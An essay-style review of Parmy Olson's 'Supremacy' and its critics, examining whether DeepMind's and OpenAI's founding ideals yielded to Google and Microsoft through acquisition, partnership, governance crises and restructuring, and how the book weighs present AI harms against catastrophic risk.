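# Parmy Olson's "Supremacy" and its reviewers: did AI founders' ideals yield to Google and Microsoft?

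## The book, its argument and its prize

Parmy Olson, a London-based technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, published *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World* in September 2024. It is about Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Olson argues that both men set out to build powerful AI for the good of humanity and wanted to keep the largest technology companies from controlling it, but that Hassabis came to depend on Google and Altman on Microsoft. The book won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award for 2024.

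DeepMind and OpenAI both aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Nobody has set an exact threshold for it. Olson spoke of AI "as capable as the human brain" in Hendrix's interview with her, *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024), and of AI that "surpasses our brains" on Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, in the same month. She also told Keen that AGI was a fringe theory in 2010 and that scientists who mentioned it risked ridicule.

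### Two biographies and a polemic

Olson reported for Forbes and The Wall Street Journal before she joined Bloomberg, and she had already written a book about the hackers of Anonymous. At the Journal she was the first to report that DeepMind, by then a Google subsidiary, was secretly working to break away. She told Hendrix that this little-known episode was one of her reasons for writing *Supremacy*. It helps explain why the book focuses far more on who controls the technology than on how it works. In a blog review also titled *Supremacy*, Fowlie (2026) warned readers not to expect an explanation of how AI works.

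Hassabis grew up in north London and at thirteen was among the world's highest-ranked junior chess players. He started a computer-games company that failed, took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, and founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Altman grew up in St Louis and dropped out of Stanford. *The two men who created artificial intelligence*, Nevil Gibson's review for the New Zealand business publication NBR, recounts that Altman launched his first company, Loopt, at nineteen and later ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. He then founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others.

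Olson told Keen that the two laboratories reflected their founders. Hassabis cared about prestige. He told his engineers that DeepMind would measure its success by winning two or three Nobel Prizes in ten years, and he gave most of his time to researchers with doctorates. Altman was more of a businessman and filled OpenAI with engineers, hackers and former start-up founders, many of whom he interviewed himself.

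St. Martin's Press published the book in the United States on 10 September 2024, and Macmillan Business published it in Britain. The first half follows the two careers. A middle section covers the ethics of AI and academic researchers' reliance on company money, and Olson described the last quarter to Keen On America as "almost like a polemic by me". She chose biography deliberately, telling Hendrix that every part of an app exists because some person decided on it. She wanted readers to see those people so that technology would not seem abstract and beyond anyone's control. This focus on individuals is slightly at odds with her argument that the founders' decisions count for less than the economic forces acting on them.

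Gibson notes that Olson finished the text in March 2024. So she could cover the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, but not the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that Hassabis shared in October 2024 or the low-cost Chinese model from DeepSeek that drove down technology shares soon afterwards. Pan Macmillan has since issued an updated edition with a new preface.

### The yielding thesis

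Olson's central claim is that the founders' ideals gave way to the commercial demands of the companies that paid for their research. She sets out her reasoning in the prologue to *Supremacy* (Olson 2025, Lithuanian edition), starting with the scale of the founders' ambitions. Hassabis hoped that AGI would help him make discoveries about the origin of life and the nature of reality, and find cures for disease. Altman hoped that it would make everyone richer. Both believed at first that companies such as Google and Microsoft should not have full control of it, because they put profit ahead of human welfare, and both spent years looking for a new way to organise a laboratory so that the public came first.

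To build the most powerful software in history, the founders needed money and computing power, and Silicon Valley was the best source of both. Gibson also counts the salaries that top researchers could command among the costs. Fowlie writes that the two men needed computing power "that only billions of dollars could buy", which ruled out most other backers.

The cost of pursuing AGI made the founders dependent on large companies. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google and Altman formed a partnership with Microsoft, and from then on they could not pursue AGI without companies whose purposes differed from theirs. Those companies, Olson told Hendrix, "are optimizing for profit and growth, not for societal benefit". To reach AGI at all, the founders had to let their humanitarian goals "fade into the background". Olson adds in the prologue that control by a handful of companies brought the public weaker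 competition, deeper intrusions into privacy and new forms of racial and gender bias.

Olson's preferred image for this is the "gravitational pull" of the large technology companies. She also told Hendrix that "this is really a story about control", and that she would have called the book *Governance* if anyone would buy a book with that title. The prologue compares Hassabis and Altman to Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who fought over whose system would carry electricity to millions of customers. Westinghouse's more efficient standard prevailed, but in Olson's telling the real winner was a corporation, General Electric. Google and Microsoft take General Electric's place in the comparison.

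Cost seems to be only part of Olson's explanation for why the laboratories gave up their original ethical vision. When Hendrix asked whether they could ever have kept it, Olson answered that, in the world as it is, "maybe that would've always been the inevitable outcome". But in the prologue she also blames the founders' wish to get ahead, their egos, a certain naivety and the strange ideologies around them. The book's closing lines, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, also lean towards the founders' own motives. Olson places Altman and Hassabis among innovators who "tweaked their ideals to stay in a race and build power", calls the result "some of the most transformative technology we have ever seen", and ends with "Now to find out the price."

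A person who changes an ideal slightly to stay in a race has made a choice, which is hard to reconcile with the metaphor of gravity. If cost alone explains the outcome, almost any founder with the same goal would have had the same outcome, and only another source of money or firm regulation could have changed it. If rivalry explains it, a founder content to come second might have kept a smaller laboratory independent. Olson holds both views and does not say how much each explains.

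Michael Hiltzik, whose Los Angeles Times review ran in Malaysia's The Star as *A new book chronicles the battle over AI* (2024), criticized the ending for a different reason. He thought Olson was right to ask whether the founders and their corporate partners deserve trust, but found the phrase about transformative technology presumptuous because people had said the same about AI before, and about many other inventions that came to nothing.

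### Three ideals under one word

The founders' "ideals" covered several aims, and reviewers often conflate them. The independence ideal is to keep powerful AI out of the control of any one profit-seeking company. OpenAI's start as a nonprofit reflected this aim, as did the outside ethics board that DeepMind's founders wanted but failed to secure. The public-benefit ideal is to use AI to cure disease, advance science or spread wealth rather than to earn profit. The catastrophe-prevention ideal is to stop advanced AI from causing disaster on the scale of a society or all of humanity.

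The founders' ideals, as Olson describes them, are mostly independence and public benefit. In her interviews, the "humanitarian goals" that fade are curing disease, solving climate change and bringing abundance to everyone. When she discusses governance, the ideal is independence. She told Hendrix she was intrigued that both founders worried "not about killer robots" but about corporate control. Olson links the two ideals in her own summary of the book, *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, where she writes that the founders wanted a say over who controlled AI because they doubted that a profit-seeking owner would use it for humanity.

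Preventing catastrophe is a minor theme in the book. An extract, *Battle to Win the AI Race*, describes how Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI board member, tried to arrange a dinner between Altman and Hassabis after an AI safety conference in 2017. Altman disliked the idea, arguing that Hassabis was uncooperative and seemed unconcerned about the existential risks that Altman was trying to prevent. So Altman professed this ideal early on and criticized Hassabis for seeming not to share it. Olson told Keen that Musk co-founded OpenAI because he feared AI as a threat to human existence and worried that Google would control AGI.

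A laboratory can fail at one of the three aims and still achieve another, so it matters which one has yielded. It may lose its independence and still do science of great public value, as DeepMind did under Google's ownership with the work on proteins that won Hassabis his Nobel Prize. An independent laboratory may also build something dangerous. Evidence that Google tightened its hold on DeepMind therefore shows a loss of independence, but judging the other two ideals requires evidence of what Google did with the technology.

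### A prize for a race well told

The judges announced their choice on 9 December 2024 at a ceremony in London. According to The Bookseller (2024), the award goes to the book that provides the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". Olson received £30,000, and each of the five runners-up received £10,000. According to the announcement, published by Modern Diplomacy as *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2024), Roula Khalaf, editor of the Financial Times, chaired a panel that included the economist Mohamed El-Erian, Mitchell Baker of the software company Mozilla, and Peter Harrison, the outgoing chief executive of the investment firm Schroders.

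Khalaf praised a "deeply reported account" that framed the development of AI as a "thrilling race to master the technology, build a business" and dominate the future. Harrison called the book timely and compelling, with insights into the technology that readers could not find elsewhere. Neither mentioned the founders' ideals, Google or Microsoft. Their published reasons concern the reporting and storytelling, which are the qualities the criterion covers, and do not show that the panel endorsed the thesis that the founders' ideals yielded to the two companies.

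Andrew Hill, the Financial Times journalist who organises the prize but is not on the list of judges, had described the book rather differently five weeks earlier in Roell's 2024 interview *The Best Business Books of 2024*. He too mentioned the rivalry, but then gave what he called Olson's "line", that the two men had a vision of a world-altering technology and "have been corralled by corporate interests", so that the technology became a commercial product. He read the book as a warning about weak safeguards and the loss of an idealistic vision, and he thought that OpenAI's latest moves towards a for-profit form had confirmed Olson's argument.

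Hill also raised two doubts. He and his colleagues had asked how far any book on such a fast-moving subject could stand the test of time, which is one of the prize's sub-criteria. His second doubt was about Olson's argument. Someone had pointed out to him that Google and Microsoft have competitors, and he thought the speed at which AI start-ups were developing reduced the risk of an oligopoly.

### The first notices

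Cover quotations are weaker evidence than any of this, because publishers choose them to sell copies and they do not show whether the critic believed the argument. Pan Macmillan advertises the book with "Astonishing" from the Financial Times, "A compelling warning" from The Times and "A riveting tale" from New Scientist. A longer version of the Financial Times quotation credits Olson with "exclusive access to a network of high-ranking sources", but the same phrase appears in the publisher's description reproduced on BookBrowse, so it may have started as sales copy.

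The trade notices are more useful. These single-paragraph reviews help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Their writers had no room to test Olson's reporting, but each said what they took from the book.

Publishers Weekly reviewed *Supremacy* (2024) on 17 June, almost three months before publication. Olson frames the story as a clash of titans, which Khalaf would later praise, but the reviewer found "surprisingly little direct conflict" between Hassabis and Altman apart from a tense dinner in 2020, when Hassabis accused Altman of helping bad actors by releasing GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The reviewer fully accepted Olson's thesis, and saw the book as proof of "how quickly humanitarian ideals devolve into brazen profit-seeking" in Silicon Valley.

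The details in that review suggest a more complicated story than its verdict. According to the reviewer, Altman gave up OpenAI's nonprofit status because he believed humanity would benefit if OpenAI created the technology as soon as possible. If so, the ideal of independence gave way partly to the ideal of public benefit before either gave way to profit.

The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews accepted that the founders underwent a "gradual erosion of their idealism" and accepted Olson's complaint that very little regulation restrains the industry. In blaming "reckless greed and ambition" for driving innovation in the field, the reviewer was harsher than Olson, who told Hendrix she saw no "real Machiavellian intent" in either founder.

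In a review dated 1 September, Booklist gave *Supremacy* (2024) a star, its mark of special merit. The reviewer sees both men as idealists and blames competition, saying the need to be first led them to abandon cautious plans in favour of rapid development and badly planned releases. The review treats responsible development and freedom from Big Tech as a single aim, and it commends Olson's warning that talk of existential threat draws attention away from harms AI already causes. It also says that both men "sold control of their creations" to Microsoft and Google. This is accurate for DeepMind, which Google bought outright, but too strong for OpenAI because, as Gibson points out, Microsoft was at first its chief financial backer, with no direct equity or control.

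## How control passed to Google and Microsoft

Google gained legal control of DeepMind by buying it in January 2014, but Microsoft has never had legal control of OpenAI. Olson presents both histories as one story of ideals yielding to commerce, and most reviewers did the same. The legal differences between the two deals show how well that story fits each laboratory.

### DeepMind under an owner

DeepMind began as a start-up with shareholders and was never a nonprofit. Few investors wanted to back a company that planned to build AGI. Legg told Olson, in a passage Gibson quotes, that the founders needed "someone crazy enough" to fund them. The Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel put in £1.4 million, and Musk also invested early. Olson told Hendrix that Musk later tried to buy DeepMind with Tesla stock and that the founders turned him down.

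Google first approached DeepMind in 2013, and its co-founder Larry Page built the relationship with Hassabis that led to the sale. The sale gave Google the power to sell the company or replace its managers, which the founders and their investors had held as shareholders. Besides the money, the founders got promises that an ethics board would oversee DeepMind's most powerful technology and that nobody would use that technology for military purposes. The companies did not publish the terms, and DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board.

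Promises gave the founders much less control than shares would have, because shares carry votes. If a company broke its promise, the founders could only complain, go to court if the contract allowed it, or leave. DeepMind's leaders spent several years trying to leave Google. They designed what they called a "global interest corporation," which Olson compared to a charity or a United Nations body, and wanted an ethics board of eminent outsiders to govern it if it ever reached AGI. DeepMind approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected with the United Nations and several universities. According to Olson, some agreed to serve.

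Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal the next month. Singh (2021) summarised her report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. DeepMind's proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The founders had wanted outsiders to keep a check on Google, but instead an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge's report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, suggested that Google refused because it was covering DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted a commercial return on its researchers.

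In his review, *AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World*, David A. Price, who wrote a history of the Bletchley Park codebreakers, says that in Olson's telling Google "essentially reneged on its pledges", but that there is "no indication she asked Google for comment". Nobody disputes that DeepMind wanted to leave Google and stayed, and Legg discussed the outcome with Olson on the record. The accusation that Google acted in bad faith is less certain. Price describes the 2014 sale as a deal that Hassabis "believed would allow his company independence", which doesn't show that the contract guaranteed it. Google might have answered that the founders read more into the agreement than it contained. Without the text of the agreement or Google's account of it, a reader cannot tell whether Google broke a promise or had only made a vague one.

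The last step came in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT runs, but Google had made little commercial use of it. Olson blames a "lumbering bureaucracy" and Google's need to protect its search and advertising business. Price finds this explanation convincing but conventional. Before the merger, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months according to Diplomatic Courier, although Gibson puts the figure at 30 million.

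Google already owned DeepMind, but the merger ended much of the freedom the laboratory had kept in practice. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, which built Gemini, Google's rival to the models behind ChatGPT. "Instead of becoming a bit more independent, we became integral to Google itself," Legg told Olson. Google's commercial interests set the pace of its AI releases, slowing them before ChatGPT and speeding them up afterwards.

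Hassabis stopped running the unit day to day in August 2026 and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He said the move was his own decision and would give him time for "the big picture". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

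Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, meaning a business that may put other goals ahead of profit. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not in its strict financial interest, and that leaving a public company gave him more room to pursue science. DeepMind's founders reasoned similarly when they tried to break away. But Google will be Discovery Loop's investor and cloud provider, roughly the role Microsoft took at OpenAI in 2019.

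### OpenAI under a nonprofit board

Google's purchase of DeepMind was one reason OpenAI was founded. Olson told Hendrix that Musk had seen some of DeepMind's work as an investor and wanted an open laboratory that no large technology company controlled. He and Altman started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's board had the final say, including over hiring and firing the chief executive.

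Musk left that board in February 2018, well over a year before Microsoft's first investment. OpenAI (2019) noted his departure in *OpenAI LP*, its March 2019 announcement of a new capped-profit company. The company was a partnership in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Olson calls the design "a byzantine mishmash of the non-profit and corporate worlds".

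The partnership's operating agreement also said that OpenAI's duties to its mission and charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and every investor had to accept that term. Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others later quoted the clause in Not For Private Gain, their campaign against the company's conversion to an ordinary business.

Microsoft invested on 22 July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced the partnership. OpenAI (2019), in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI*, said Microsoft would invest $1 billion, work with it on supercomputers, and become its exclusive cloud provider. Two days later Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with OpenAI's origins, calling its founding "a valiant stand" and describing the new arrangement as getting into bed with Microsoft.

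Two reviewers of *Supremacy* misdescribe parts of these events. Publishers Weekly writes that Altman abandoned OpenAI's nonprofit status so that it could take Microsoft's money, but the nonprofit kept control of the new company. Gibson writes that OpenAI set up its board as part of the 2019 partnership with Microsoft, but OpenAI had published a list of the board's members that March, before Microsoft invested. The directors owed Microsoft nothing, but Gibson's account would make their later revolt look like a dispute within an arrangement Microsoft had helped to create.

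Microsoft did not receive a board seat either. Price describes the result as a strategic partnership that gave Altman the independence he wanted and gave Microsoft technology to distinguish its products from competitors'. This is accurate about voting control but omits OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI relied on one company for the machines on which it trained its models and would have struggled to leave.

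Microsoft needed OpenAI as well. In *Review: Supremacy*, Wendy M. Grossman highlights Olson's report that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was furious to learn that some 5,000 of his employees working on AI lagged behind fewer than 200 people at OpenAI.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, yet it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Nadella soon offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board. Microsoft then took a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it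 gave up in July 2024.

Gibson concludes that Nadella "effectively brought OpenAI under more direct corporate control". That is too strong as a legal claim, since the nonprofit's board kept all its powers, including the power to dismiss Altman again. But the directors had already used that power and achieved nothing, because they could not stop the staff from leaving and Microsoft could afford to hire all of them.

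Microsoft did not do this alone. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many were about to sell some of their shares at a price that depended on the company's survival. But their threat to resign was credible largely because Microsoft, which had the computers they needed, had already offered to hire them. The episode is the best evidence for Olson's account of OpenAI. It shows Microsoft's bargaining power, since the company had no legal right to decide who ran the laboratory.

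### An acquisition and a partnership

Grossman writes that the two founders "fought the money, and the money won". She accepts that both tried repeatedly to keep their companies independent, but blames their defeat on the belief, common among "geek founders with more IQ points than sense", that they could take the money without giving up control. The research cost more than universities or ordinary venture capital could provide, and she recalls the researcher Vladan Joler's remark that AI is arriving "pre-monopolized". She also thinks the laboratories lost their transparency because of the alliances.

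Grossman's summary treats the two cases as more alike than they were. She says that Hassabis and Altman both ended up working for large commercial companies. Hassabis did, but Altman never joined Microsoft, although he came within days of doing so in November 2023. Price calls Altman's arrangement "quite different" from DeepMind's and does not describe it as a surrender.

Google had more direct control over DeepMind than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Google could refuse when DeepMind asked to leave, and it ordered DeepMind to merge with another laboratory. Microsoft could not prevent OpenAI's board from dismissing Altman or vote to reinstate him. To get him back, it had to make the alternative worse for everyone else.

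If the claim that the founders' ideals yielded means that control passed to a large company, it fits DeepMind closely and OpenAI only in part. If it means that the need for money came to shape what the laboratories did, it fits both. Grossman's wording suits the second meaning better than Olson's comparison of Google and Microsoft with General Electric, because Grossman's wording does not require a single corporate winner. OpenAI later became less dependent on Microsoft by taking money and computing power from other companies. This served the narrow ideal of keeping AI out of any one company's hands, but it did not make OpenAI less dependent on investors.

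Hassabis arguably made the better bargain. Selling to Google gave him a parent company with enormous cash flow, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack, and according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, he understood this at the time. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports Mallaby's view that people saw the scientist in Hassabis and underestimated the competitor, who had shipped commercial video games before he founded DeepMind. If Mallaby is right, the sale was partly strategic, and Olson's picture of an idealist drawn in by Google needs some correction.

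DeepMind gave up its independence once, while OpenAI had to return to investors repeatedly. Investors in two funding rounds before May 2025 reportedly gained the right to reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not free itself from its nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. A partnership can therefore put a laboratory under more commercial pressure than an acquisition does, even if the laboratory's board stays in charge.

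### Weapons and a restructuring

Two events since Olson finished her book bear on her claim. The first came on 4 February 2025, when Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the new principles in a company blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

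The change supports Olson's argument about independence. The founders had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale, but eleven years later the policy that mattered was Google's, and Google could rewrite it unilaterally. The change is weaker evidence that profit was the motive. Defence contracts are lucrative, but Hassabis and Manyika gave a geopolitical reason in the post they signed. It is unclear from the post whether Hassabis had changed his mind or was defending his employer's decision. The 2018 list was also a separate commitment from the 2014 promise, so its removal does not prove that Google broke the terms of the sale.

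OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 is harder to judge. In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control and take equity worth billions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI then argued that it had to restructure for the nonprofit to be well funded. It retreated in May 2025, when Altman told employees, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that the nonprofit would stay in control, as Fortune (2025) reported. Axios judged in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that this left him only partway to his goal.

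Under the final terms, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. Microsoft received about 27 percent and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent, but the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Microsoft keeps a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20 percent, until independent experts verify that OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and it has no rights to OpenAI's hardware.

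OpenAI came out of these negotiations more independent of Microsoft and more open to investors. The change in its legal duties may matter more than the percentages. The old operating agreement put the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The directors of a public benefit corporation must ordinarily balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general secured an exception for questions of safety and security, on which the directors may consider only the mission. On other questions, they have a stronger legal duty to consider profit than they did in 2019.

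That is a real loss for the public-benefit ideal, and it happened much as one would expect from Olson's thesis. But the investors did not get everything they wanted. Two state officials with legal authority over charities helped keep the nonprofit in control after OpenAI's management had planned to end its control.

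## Which dangers the book takes seriously

DeepMind and OpenAI both promised to develop AI safely, but people in the field disagree about what safety means. For researchers in "AI safety" it mostly means keeping advanced systems under human control so that they do not cause disasters, including human extinction. Altman and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers in "AI ethics" are more concerned with the harm that existing systems already do, and Olson also gives priority to this harm.

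Booklist praised Olson's warning that fear of extinction distracts from harms such as AI that perpetuates bias, feeds polarization and takes human oversight out of decisions that affect people's lives. A literary agency's pitch for the book, Agence Eliane Benisti's *SUPREMACY de Parmy Olson*, describes the "real threat" as the "silent, profit-driven spread" of flawed technology into industry, education and medicine. The pitch is sales copy, but it matches Booklist's reading.

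Olson's priorities affect her verdict on the founders. A lab might work hard on controlling future systems while selling products that discriminate against job applicants today. Someone who mainly fears extinction could say the lab had kept its ideals, but Olson would disagree.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Olson's main example of an unwelcome warning comes from Google, in the chapter "The Fight Back". In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked when a language model, a system trained to predict how likely a word is in its context, becomes too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2019, and its Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion in 2021.

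"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objected first to the carbon emissions from training language models. An earlier study had estimated that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That estimate included an automated search through many possible designs, and training BERT once took only about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper's larger objection was that emissions unfairly harmed people who didn't benefit from the models. The Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language people speak there.

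They also argued that a huge dataset is not necessarily diverse, because internet text overrepresents young people and rich countries. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the university that some people are not online and that others are but do not feel comfortable taking part. Models trained on such text pick up its stereotypes, and developers cannot easily check for them in a dataset too large to document.

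The paper's title comes from its argument that a language model produces fluent text by manipulating the form of language without understanding it, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers weigh the costs before starting, pay for careful selection and documentation of data, and explore research that does not depend on ever larger models.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", led Google's ethical AI team. Both had left Google before the paper's formal publication in March 2021, though Olson told Hendrix that Google fired them a few months after it came out. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a draft. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell the following February and accused her of moving confidential files out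 of the company. Olson thinks the dismissals drew more attention to the women's concerns.

The episode fits Olson's argument about control, since a company that employs its critics can also get rid of them. It is weaker evidence about Hassabis, because Gebru and Mitchell worked for Google, not DeepMind.

Two of the paper's warnings, about fairness and cost, still hold. In 2024 Olson cited a test of leading models against the European Union's AI Act in which companies such as Google and Microsoft did badly on fairness. Training costs have since risen greatly. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) gives the reported cost of training GPT-4 as more than $100 million and notes that such figures exclude the value of the training data, for which developers often pay nothing.

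### Price's objection

Price thinks Olson's treatment of catastrophic risk distorts her narrative, which he considers a more serious fault than her tired prose. He accuses her of a "peremptory rejection" of worries that many people close to the work share, such as an AI system taking over critical infrastructure. He does not claim to know how likely that is, but he argues that nobody can dismiss it, because nobody really knows why large language models show behaviour resembling reasoning, or what is going on inside them.

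Price says Olson treats anyone who worries about large-scale danger as a crank or a cynic. She counts Musk among the cranks for having gone "down the rabbit hole of AI doom". The cynics, in her view, talk about doom to distract from the real problem, racial and gender bias. Price agrees that bias is important but calls it a "non sequitur" to insist on choosing between the two concerns. He ends with a tweet from July 2014, before OpenAI existed, in which Altman predicted that AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever."

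Price's logic is right. A biased hiring tool does not make a dangerous future system any less likely, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it has a bad motive. Both kinds of harm may also stem from developers' trouble getting a model to behave as they intend, whether the result is a racist answer or something much worse. The book also includes dangers other than bias and rogue AI. At the 2020 dinner that Publishers Weekly picked out, Hassabis complained that people would misuse GPT-3.

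Price's argument from ignorance is weaker. Not knowing how models work is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it gives no estimate of the danger's size, which anyone dividing up a research budget needs. Olson also has a better reason for doubt than he acknowledges. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book, she complains that the people warning of extinction described the danger vaguely and seldom explained what an AI system would do, or when.

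Piers Cain, a management consultant, had a different impression. In Dialogue Review's *Supreme power*, he writes that Olson "weighs the validity of existential fears" and also tackles more immediate concerns. Kirkus Reviews also lists human annihilation among the dangers the book covers. But Cain does not report whether Olson concluded that the existential fears were valid. He does mention her discussion of how opaque AI models are, which she treats as an obstacle to finding bias. Price also starts from this opacity, but fears something worse than hidden bias.

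Olson's interview with Hendrix mostly supports Price. Olson agreed that pursuing AGI was "like a new religion" and repeated a phrase she had heard from a man who had worked with companies trying to build it, "rapture for nerds". Asked about future harms, she talked about addiction to AI companions. Yet she also thought a system with general cognitive ability would probably arrive within ten years, which gives her some reason to ask whether people will be able to control it.

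### Where the 1 percent comes from

Price's logic does not refute a more practical version of Olson's argument, because two real dangers can still compete for money and attention. Grossman writes, without giving a source, that ethicists who criticize companies over present harms have "1% or less of the funding" of people working on the safety of "superintelligences that may never exist".

The figure probably comes from a passage in the book that Shortform paraphrases. In that passage, Olson reports that European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns against facial recognition and biased algorithms, had $2.2 million to spend in 2023, and that the AI Now Institute in New York had a budget of under $1 million. She contrasts them with groups that work on catastrophic risk. She says the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave one of these groups, the Future of Life Institute, $25 million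 in 2021. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $5 million to the Center for AI Safety and $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley.

Olson's amounts do not work out to 1 percent. The two ethics budgets total about 13 percent of a $25 million gift, or 8 percent of all three donations. But the Future of Life Institute's published accounts valued the cryptocurrency Buterin gave at about $665 million, and the two budgets equal about half of 1 percent of that. Olson also says that $25 million exceeded the annual funding of all AI ethics organizations combined, which would put the whole field below 4 percent of the actual gift. A hundredfold gap is therefore possible, though these comparisons are between one year's spending and a gift that the institute could spend over many years.

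The total for ethics depends heavily on which groups one counts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reports that a single university programme, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at MIT and Harvard, received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. That averages over $4 million a year, more than the two groups in Olson's example had between them. The balance has probably shifted since then. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, reports half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics, fairness and governance. However, his article is on a commercial site for grant-seekers, and his survey of ethics funding includes $40 million from Open Philanthropy, so it is not a sound basis for calculating a new ratio.

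At best, Grossman's figure loosely describes charitable giving in the early 2020s. It leaves out what companies spend on their own ethics and safety teams. It also cannot show which danger is greater or whether one cause took money from the other, since donors who fear extinction might not have given to AI ethics instead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, considers AI safety "underfunded relative to the scale of the risks". Both fields are tiny compared with the industry they study. Investors put $21 billion into generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to Shortform's summary.

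### Is AI worth building?

Price thinks Olson underestimates what AI might do, whereas Hiltzik finds her "overly captivated" by the technology's potential. He admires her reporting and her portraits of the founders, but says she gives too little space to the long history of AI hype. Olson writes in her prologue that she has never seen a field move so quickly. Hiltzik replies that thirteen years or so of covering technology may not have given her enough perspective.

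Hiltzik's own history of AI begins in the 1950s, when researchers started predicting that faster computers would close the gap with human intelligence. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote that a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Hiltzik believes that today's chatbots produce the same illusion. He says they rework human writing into the generic prose of press releases, student essays and greeting cards. So he wondered whether AI would change the world or "fizzle out", and compared it with the dot-com boom and cryptocurrency. He agrees with Olson that talk of catastrophe distracts people from nearer problems, although his examples are copyright infringement and chatbots that make up answers.

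AI has already progressed beyond his forecast. W. S. Vincent noted in a review of the book that by late 2025 one person in ten used ChatGPT every week, and AI was spreading into coding, law and medicine. The systems have become much more capable since. Investors may still lose a great deal of money, but they also did in the dot-com crash, and the internet transformed commerce anyway.

The same progress weakens the "Stochastic Parrots" paper's argument about meaning, at least as a guide to what language models can do. Even if they only manipulate the form of language, they can do a wide range of skilled work. The paper's arguments about cost and bias do not depend on the models being weak.

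Joshua Huminski, who runs a national security programme at a Washington research centre, writes in Diplomatic Courier that *Supremacy* leaves "unasked" whether generative AI, and eventually AGI, "is worth it in the end", a question that better models cannot settle. He thinks the race to be first replaced any real reflection on what the technology was for. He argues that founders absorbed in utopia or extinction find it easy to overlook people who live from one paycheck to the next and watch a machine take over their jobs, and the poorly paid workers who label images for AI companies and see some of the worst material on the internet.

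Progress in AI removes only one argument against building it, that it does not work. A more capable system might cure more diseases and also put more people out of work. Whether that is worth it depends partly on who benefits and who is harmed, which benchmarks do not measure.

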